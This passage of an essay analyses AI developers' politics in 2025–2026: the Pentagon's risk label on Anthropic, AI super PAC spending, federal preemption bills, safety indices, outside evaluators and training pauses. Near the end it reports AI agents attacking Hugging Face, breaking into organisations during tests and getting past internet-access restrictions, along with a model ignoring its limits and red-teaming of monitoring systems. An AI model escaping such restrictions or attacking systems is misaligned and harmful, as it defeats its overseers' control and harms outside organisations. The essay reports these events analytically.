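In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the government had backed away from its original claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude once the military had installed it. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press. The day after Hegseth formally approved the label, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

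The appeals court majority in Washington gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also found that Anthropic's support for AI regulation was not the reason the Pentagon acted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading of the law, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

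Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

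The two sides still disagree sharply. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two restrictions in the court record. The label had not ruined the company, which the stock market valued at almost $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

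#### What the Pentagon punished

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have doubted Anthropic's account of the risks. At the February meeting Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and he didn't claim that the model was unsafe. He complained that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He may have believed Anthropic and still punished it for acting on its concerns, whereas the political explanation depends on officials rewarding companies they believe.

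Refusing put a $200 million agreement at risk. A careless company would be unlikely to do that over two uses that, according to Amodei, had not held back the military's adoption of Claude. The refusal would therefore be strong evidence of caution to someone looking for a cautious developer, but Hegseth took it as evidence that Anthropic might say no during a war.

If companies responded according to their regulatory exposure, Anthropic would have given in, because the government had threatened it with serious harm and set a deadline. Anthropic did give up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, but it kept the last two. The simplest explanation is conviction, though the company may also have expected other audiences to reward it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it, and four technology trade groups also filed in support. That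 support may partly reflect self-interest, since any company that sells to the government had reason to fear the precedent.

Even within the government, officials were divided over Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Amodei and senior White House officials then had what the company called productive talks about working together, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using the model. Officials who needed Mythos to protect their networks evidently worried less than others about Anthropic's terms, and the company's reputation alone would not have met that need.

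### Money in place of credibility

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump", while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had given a lot. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk* (2026) puts Brockman's gift at $25 million. Amodei later apologised for the memo, according to Gold. He was not a neutral witness, and OpenAI had also offered the Pentagon something more useful than a donation, an agreement to supply AI, which it announced within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

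The suspicion is still reasonable, because a donor doesn't need officials to believe what it says about safety. During the 2026 midterm elections, people in the industry spent heavily to gain influence, though they couldn't be sure of getting much.

#### The rival networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the two men's total political spending at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million. The Brockmans' total would match $25 million for Leading the Future plus the $25 million that Amodei complained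 about.

Public First, which supports stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit did not use the money for elections. The condition means less than it seems to, because a group that has $20 million for issue advertising from one donor can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns.

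Meta concentrated on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on them through its own committees, which support candidates friendly to the AI industry. This is company money, so it is clearer evidence of Meta's policy ambition than Brockman's gifts are of OpenAI's. The spending also fits Meta's refusal to sign the EU code, because a company that can help choose legislators has less need to persuade them that its models are safe. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans in November, which may make Meta's aims harder to achieve, but those results are weak evidence of how Meta's candidates for state legislatures did.

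#### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the two national networks range from about $50 million to well over $100 million. One of these totals comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | Leading the Future |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count |
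| Tech Influence Watch | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only |

The top two figures add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's total. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency groups together, of which $170 million came from crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI, so White's figures are consistent with each other.

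The gap probably comes from what each count includes. The tracker covers only Congress, but Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Public First may have included issue advertising and running costs, which are not tied to a particular race. The $79 million figure is better for comparing the networks' effect on Congress, while the larger totals are more useful for judging how much their donors wanted influence.

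#### The Bores primary

The largest fight was over one seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge found $21.3 million in federal records for the two networks combined, slightly less than the roughly $23 million these rounded figures add up to.

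Bores lost, and NDTV Profit suggests that this may have been Leading the Future's most prominent achievement. But Bores's side spent almost twice as much as its opponents, so the group's money probably didn't decide the race. It certainly didn't replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The spending may have worked better as a warning to other legislators that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

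The victory also damaged Leading the Future. Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million after heavy pressure from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the network in October. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Brockman's withdrawal is one of the clearer cases in which criticism seems to have changed conduct. The critics were employees, whom OpenAI needs, and they objected to a specific gift that he could easily withhold. The political explanation doesn't apply here, because the pressure didn't come from government. Brockman may also have concluded that the money was wasted.

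#### What the money bought

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two not yet called when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. These rates mostly reflect which races each side chose. A network that backs safe incumbents will nearly always win, and Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general elections.

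Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost a state Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida the network's candidate for governor won but came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal AI safeguards.

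Candidates now have a reason to avoid the AI industry's money, which makes it harder for companies to buy access to them. Careful companies therefore have more reason to use their safety record to get a hearing.

Two of the winning candidates Public First backed, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had already written state AI laws, so Anthropic doesn't need to persuade them that AI is dangerous. Donors can improve a company's credibility in Congress by helping to elect people who already agree with it.

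Political spending that fails to win elections can still affect legislation, because a determined minority can block a bill far more easily than a majority can pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so the network needs only 41 senators to oppose it.

### What lobbying reports can show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending to Congress every quarter. Meta's reports for 2025 add up to about $26 million, against about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. These totals may exaggerate Meta's policy ambition relative to OpenAI's, because Meta spent a smaller share of its revenue on lobbying. Meta spent 0.013% of its revenue of about $201 billion, while OpenAI spent at least 0.015%, even if we use the annualised revenue figure of $20 billion.

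The reports list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on, but the company does not have to say which side it took. They also don't divide the total by subject, so nobody can tell how much Meta spent lobbying on AI rather than on children's safety, competition or privacy. Anthropic and OpenAI could report the same spending for a quarter even if Anthropic lobbied for stricter rules and OpenAI for looser ones.

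A rise in lobbying spending is also hard to interpret. Boycotted companies in McDonnell and Werner's study spent more on lobbying after activists attacked them. If Anthropic hires lobbyists to fight the Pentagon's label, its total will rise even if its wish to shape AI law hasn't changed. Lobbying reports also leave out state lobbying, most public advertising and super PACs, so they don't cover Meta's committees, Brockman's gifts or Anthropic's donation. The reports can show that a company has started paying attention to Washington, but not whether it wants officials there to believe it.

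### The contest over national rules

In Washington, companies have fought most over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. That December, Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and denied certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

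The trade group CCIA supports a single rulebook and argues mainly from cost. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. By making this kind of argument through a trade group, a company can push for preemption without anyone having to trust it on safety.

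#### From a ceiling to a floor

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. It would also have required large developers to publish safety frameworks covering both internal use and release, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups immediately objected. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum.

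On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that replaces the clause barring new state duties with floor preemption.

Suppose the federal law gives Northlake 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives it 72 hours. If the federal law is a ceiling, Northlake has 15 days everywhere, but if it is a floor, Northlake must still report to New York within 72 hours. A company that wants one set of rules gains much less from a floor, because any state can set stricter ones.

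Trahan's revision came 16 days after the Democrats won both chambers. The attack on Hugging Face had already happened when she introduced the original clause in July, so the election probably explains the change better than the attack does. Safety groups had also campaigned in her state. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the revised bill would add audits and disclosure where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

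#### OpenAI's September request

In September, two months after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. The attack made the request more urgent and gave OpenAI a reason to show it had learned from the incident.

But OpenAI had wanted a single federal system before the attack, and had backed matching state laws to bring it about, so the incidents explain only the timing and perhaps the strictness of its request. Asking for rules is also much easier than following them. OpenAI could gain credit with legislators in September even if Congress passed nothing for years.

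#### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as a promise to "self-police".

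The summer's incidents gave the White House a reason to seek the accord, but political incentives are enough to explain why the companies agreed. The accord has no legal force, and a company that refused would have offended the president and looked careless. Since all five developers signed, we can't infer from their signatures which of them takes safety most seriously. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made comparable promises to Biden three years earlier.

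Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label. The same administration was treating the company as both a security risk and a safety partner, so even the White House is not a single audience.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October a draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with members of Congress leaked. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises its main provisions:

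- The largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.
- Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.
- The department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model could foreseeably and soon cause harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion).
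- No other federal agency could suspend a model.
- The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

None of the incidents that the leading developers have disclosed caused damage on that scale. The power could still apply to a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because a judge would consider what the model might do next. The limit on other agencies wouldn't have prevented the Pentagon dispute, though it seems to be a response to it. The Pentagon stopped buying Claude and barred contractors from using it in military work, but didn't try to halt the model for everyone else.

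*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. The preemption clause was bound to cause trouble with the company's allies, because Anthropic has funded a nonprofit tied to Public First, whose co-founder had condemned preemption four months earlier. The draft would also override parts of the kind of state laws Anthropic had endorsed. A critic could see the draft as the strategy Sacks had described, in which a company's warnings about danger lead to rules that the company writes. A supporter could reply that Anthropic was proposing to let a court halt Anthropic's own models.

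Anthropic had published the ideas behind the draft in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the summer's incidents can't explain the draft's basic design, though they probably made Congress more willing to listen. Anthropic's wish to shape policy better explains the draft, and also why the company showed it to legislators in private. That choice hurt Anthropic when the text leaked, because people who had trusted it to speak openly about regulation learned of its proposal from the press.

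#### The new Congress

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that a new cross-party caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members. Committees with subpoena power will be able to demand documents that companies now keep private. All five developers therefore face more regulatory exposure in Washington, even if Congress passes no new law.

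A safety reputation should also be worth more there, though perhaps not as much as Anthropic hopes. Voters were angry about data centres and jobs as well as dangerous models, and a safety framework does nothing for someone who objects to a data centre next door. Democrats don't always admire companies that warn about their own products, either. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack tech leaders who build bunkers while warning that their AI could cause human extinction. Ossoff treated such warnings as a reason to distrust the people who gave them, while Sacks thought they were a trick to obtain regulation.

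Companies still won't be able to ignore Trump, because the Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need to overcome a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override his veto. A company has to deal with both an administration that dislikes burdensome rules and committee chairs who want to know why it didn't have better safeguards.

Close ties to the White House can hurt a company with the new committees. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump, and in December 2025 he got permission to sell advanced chips to approved customers in China. When Huang lost his job in November 2026 after a scandal, Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it did. Democrats have promised to investigate both the company's leadership and the administration, and Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists. It has also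 announced stricter checks on where its chips go.

The change of power will test the political explanation in 2027. Meta and xAI have relied less on a safety reputation than Anthropic has, and the new committees give them more reason to want one. If they begin to answer specific safety complaints before a new law or serious incident forces them to, political incentives will be a likely cause. If they mainly hire Democratic lobbyists, as Nvidia is trying to do, they will be appealing to the new officials while still treating their critics as before.

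## What changes in response: statements, documents or conduct

When the new committee chairs press AI companies on safety in 2027, a company could respond with a speech, a revised policy or a delayed model. If it only wants to impress officials, it would probably choose a response they can easily see. Researchers have scored AI companies on their promises and practices, which provides a rough way to test this.

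### Scores for the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that had agreed to the Biden administration's eight voluntary commitments by July 2024. xAI was not among them. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

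| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (the lowest) | 13.3% |

Meta spends far more on lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic but scored lower than either, so political effort alone doesn't predict the score.

The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing changed little, but the scores can't show what a company would have done if it hadn't signed.

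Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies scored two-thirds at most, so the average of all 16 can't be above 21%.

The study measures disclosure, so it can't show whether companies neglect the work that outsiders can't see. A company may guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, because the details would help thieves. Meta's zero is also less worrying than it looks, since Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

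Its best support for the political explanation is the narrower result that only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing information with the government. They got it because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models, which is harder to fake than a published policy. Both companies also wanted influence over officials.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded only the areas they knew, decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and gave marks from A to F. The table shows the average marks for the five developers compared here.

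| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Plans for controlling far more capable AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| **Overall** | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

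The overall grade is a poor test of the political explanation because it partly measures political behaviour. In the information sharing category, companies get credit for signing the EU code and supporting safety laws. The grade for current harms is a better test because it depends on benchmark results, safeguards and reported incidents.

Anthropic still leads on current harms, and Meta and xAI are still behind. All five companies score lower there than on information sharing, by 0.6 to 0.7 of a grade point for four of them and a full point for xAI. The companies with better reputations therefore don't seem to owe them to publicity more than the others do. This comparison is rough, because different experts may have graded the two areas by different standards.

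The Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai show the reverse pattern, with a better grade for current harms (C-) than for information sharing (D). They publish less than Meta but get a better grade for harms, so a company's openness doesn't reliably indicate how it behaves.

Wanting to influence regulation does not guarantee a good grade either. Meta wants influence but received a D+. Anthropic, which campaigns for stricter rules, ranked first, but Google ranked third even though the reviewers called it "largely uncooperative on policy". This pattern is consistent with the idea that companies need credibility mainly when they ask officials to rely on their judgement about risk. But the top three also have the strongest records of safety research, and five companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

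The graders are not entirely neutral. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules, and one of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the sponsor of SB 53. Averaging the grades limits the influence of any one grader.

The index is itself a form of criticism. In a summary of the same edition, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh and for the first time didn't answer the institute's survey. The reviewers linked Meta's new attitude to a change of leadership. The institute also notes that all five developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, though the deadlines probably influenced the companies more than the index's grades did.

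A more detailed framework does not necessarily contain firmer commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found low scores throughout. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider couldn't predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

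### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

Wang and colleagues had given Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

| Date in 2025 | Pressure on Meta | Meta's response |
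|---|---|---|
| Early August | Reuters asks about the document | Meta deletes the passages on romantic conversations with children |
| 14 August | Reuters publishes its report | Meta confirms that the document is genuine and calls the examples erroneous |
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry and demands earlier drafts of the rules | |
| 25 August | 44 state attorneys general write to Meta and other AI companies | |
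| 28 August | The Washington Post reports tests in which Meta's assistant discussed suicide and eating disorders with teenage accounts | |
| 29 August | | Meta says it is training its chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with teenagers, and limits the characters they can talk to |

Journalists, not officials, caused the first change. Meta deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them and before any senator had read the story. It removed exactly what had been complained about and gave no other reason for doing so.

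Officials may have contributed to the second change, which altered how the chatbots behaved. It came two weeks after Hawley's letter and went beyond what Reuters had exposed. The subjects it covered closely match the tests described in the Washington Post, but Meta had probably started work earlier, since it could hardly have planned new training overnight. Meta admitted that its previous approach had been a mistake and called the new measures temporary.

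Within a month, Meta had issued statements, revised its rules and changed how its chatbots behaved. Outsiders could check the new behaviour by talking to a chatbot from a teenager's account, but they couldn't check the revised rules because Meta declined to release them.

Meta was unusually exposed to regulation in this case because parents, prosecutors and senators of both parties care about children's safety, and Meta was already facing lawsuits over it. The Future of Life Institute mentions a later jury finding of $375 million. A complaint about biological weapons would have had no comparable audience, so the case is weak evidence of how Meta treats criticism of its tests for catastrophic risks.

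### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Critics had long complained that developers checked their own work. In the July 2026 index, reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". On 12 September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

The remedy matches the complaint, but the cause is less clear because both companies promised to extend something they had already tried. METR, which became the main evaluator, had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI's first trial of embedded evaluators ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

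Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. It also cites its September promise and the auditing clause of the White House accord. Amodei made that promise 17 days before the accord, so the accord can't have caused it but may have made it harder to drop.

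Anthropic's wish to shape policy is a more plausible political motive. Amodei had called in June for mandatory outside testing, and the company's draft bill would require regular reviews by registered evaluators. A company that asks Congress for such a law is more convincing if it already does what the law would require.

#### The terms of access

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The terms have varied between arrangements.

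| | OpenAI's trial, July to August | Anthropic's research review, August to October | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit | A METR team | Six METR employees |
| What they could see | Internal code and documents, under escort | Internal data, and interviews with staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
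| What they could publish | A broad summary, after redactions | Their conclusions, after redactions | Their findings, which Anthropic can't veto, after narrow redactions |
| Whether they could reveal that the company had redacted something | No | Yes | Yes, and they can dispute it publicly |

Anthropic's newer arrangement gives the evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's trial did. But NDTV notes that both companies choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic has given its other partners less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

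The OpenAI trial also led to a change in conduct. The company told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw they found in its working safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

#### What Anthropic removed

The Anthropic research review examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times.

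METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

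Outsiders can't easily tell whether a deletion is meant to protect the public or Anthropic's lead, because the same deletion can do both. McCandlish may well be right about the danger, but the public has to take his word for it, and outside evaluation was meant to make that unnecessary.

Even so, the access revealed details that public documents had obscured. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private one but more reassuring.

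METR had criticised the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report. In a May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey it relied on was too small and badly framed. Six months later, METR found that the August report also understated the acceleration. Anthropic had shown METR much more in the meantime, but its public account was still weaker than the evidence it held.

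Anthropic's framework contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to thezvi. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy.

Two weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic allowed METR to publish the finding that the company was developing its models twice as fast. This is weaker evidence of openness than allowing a finding that was bad for business, because investors may have been pleased by the faster development.

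### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a conditional promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

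Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. This argument is serious, because if one company stopped for a year and a careless rival didn't, the rival would have the most capable model. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and an unconditional promise is valuable because it still applies when stopping would hurt the company.

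The political explanation doesn't easily account for this change, because Anthropic gave up the promise that safety critics valued most while it was funding a campaign for stricter AI laws and wanted officials to trust it. One reviewer wrote in the index that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse it, but Anthropic had not done so by July.

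Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Since the four companies differ in their exposure to regulation and their ambition to shape it, competition is a better explanation than politics. The law may also have contributed, because California had been able since January to penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks. That made an unconditional promise riskier to leave in a framework, though no public evidence shows that this influenced Anthropic.

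Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, but in the week the new policy took effect, it also refused to give up its last two limits on military use. The weaker pledge therefore doesn't prove that its other commitments are insincere. The military limits applied to Anthropic's own products, whereas the company thought a pause would be pointless unless others joined.

By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, though neither offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

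### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company that wants to shape the law may also treat its critics as opponents. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin made this public in October, saying that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home and that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

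The Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, also received a subpoena. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received one.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the subpoenas were a normal part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and Kwon said the company wanted to know whether Musk was paying for such opposition. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode.

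Kwon's reply explains why OpenAI would ask Encode about its donors. It doesn't fully explain why the company also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, a bill that would have regulated Musk's company as well. OpenAI's lawyers may have drafted the demands broadly, as lawyers often do. But a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to answer them whatever the motive, so the effect on critics could be much the same.

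The subpoenas probably hurt OpenAI's credibility more than they helped it. SB 53 became law anyway, and OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that what the company was doing "doesn't seem great".

As the case shows, the political explanation doesn't predict whether a company will change its conduct or make its critic's work harder. Either can reduce the threat that criticism poses to the company's influence over a bill. The choice may depend on the critic. OpenAI gave METR access to its internal code a year later, but METR had not sponsored a bill that OpenAI wanted to change or joined the other side of a lawsuit.

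### The pauses of 2026

The most expensive changes in conduct came after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic then reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers its pauses in August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers its own. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports on the September pause, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the cancelled release.

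| When | What the company held back | The stated reason or most recent incident |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
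| Late September | OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | On 20 September an agent had got past restrictions on its internet access |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given |

Within days of an agent misusing its internet access, OpenAI restricted models that use tools. The restriction fit the problem, which suggests that the incidents mattered a great deal. The trigger is disputed, however, because the Associated Press connected the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

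Liability also gave OpenAI a reason to change its conduct. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits, and a second break-in would look far worse in court if the company had carried on as before. OpenAI had commercial reasons too, since it was preparing to sell shares and few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions.

Political pressure rose in the same weeks. The European Commission had just begun to enforce the AI Act, and in September Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the industry for weeks.

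To isolate the effect of politics, we would need a company that faced the officials but had no incident, or one that had an incident but didn't face them. Meta comes closest because it also delayed a Muse model over safety and security, but Borak had listed it among the developers whose models took part in hacking incidents. Internal records might help, for example if they showed that OpenAI had decided on a pause before it knew about an inquiry.

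Politics better explains how the companies later used the pauses, when their leaders cited them in calling for stricter rules. The companies could have paused for purely technical reasons and still used the pauses to gain credibility.

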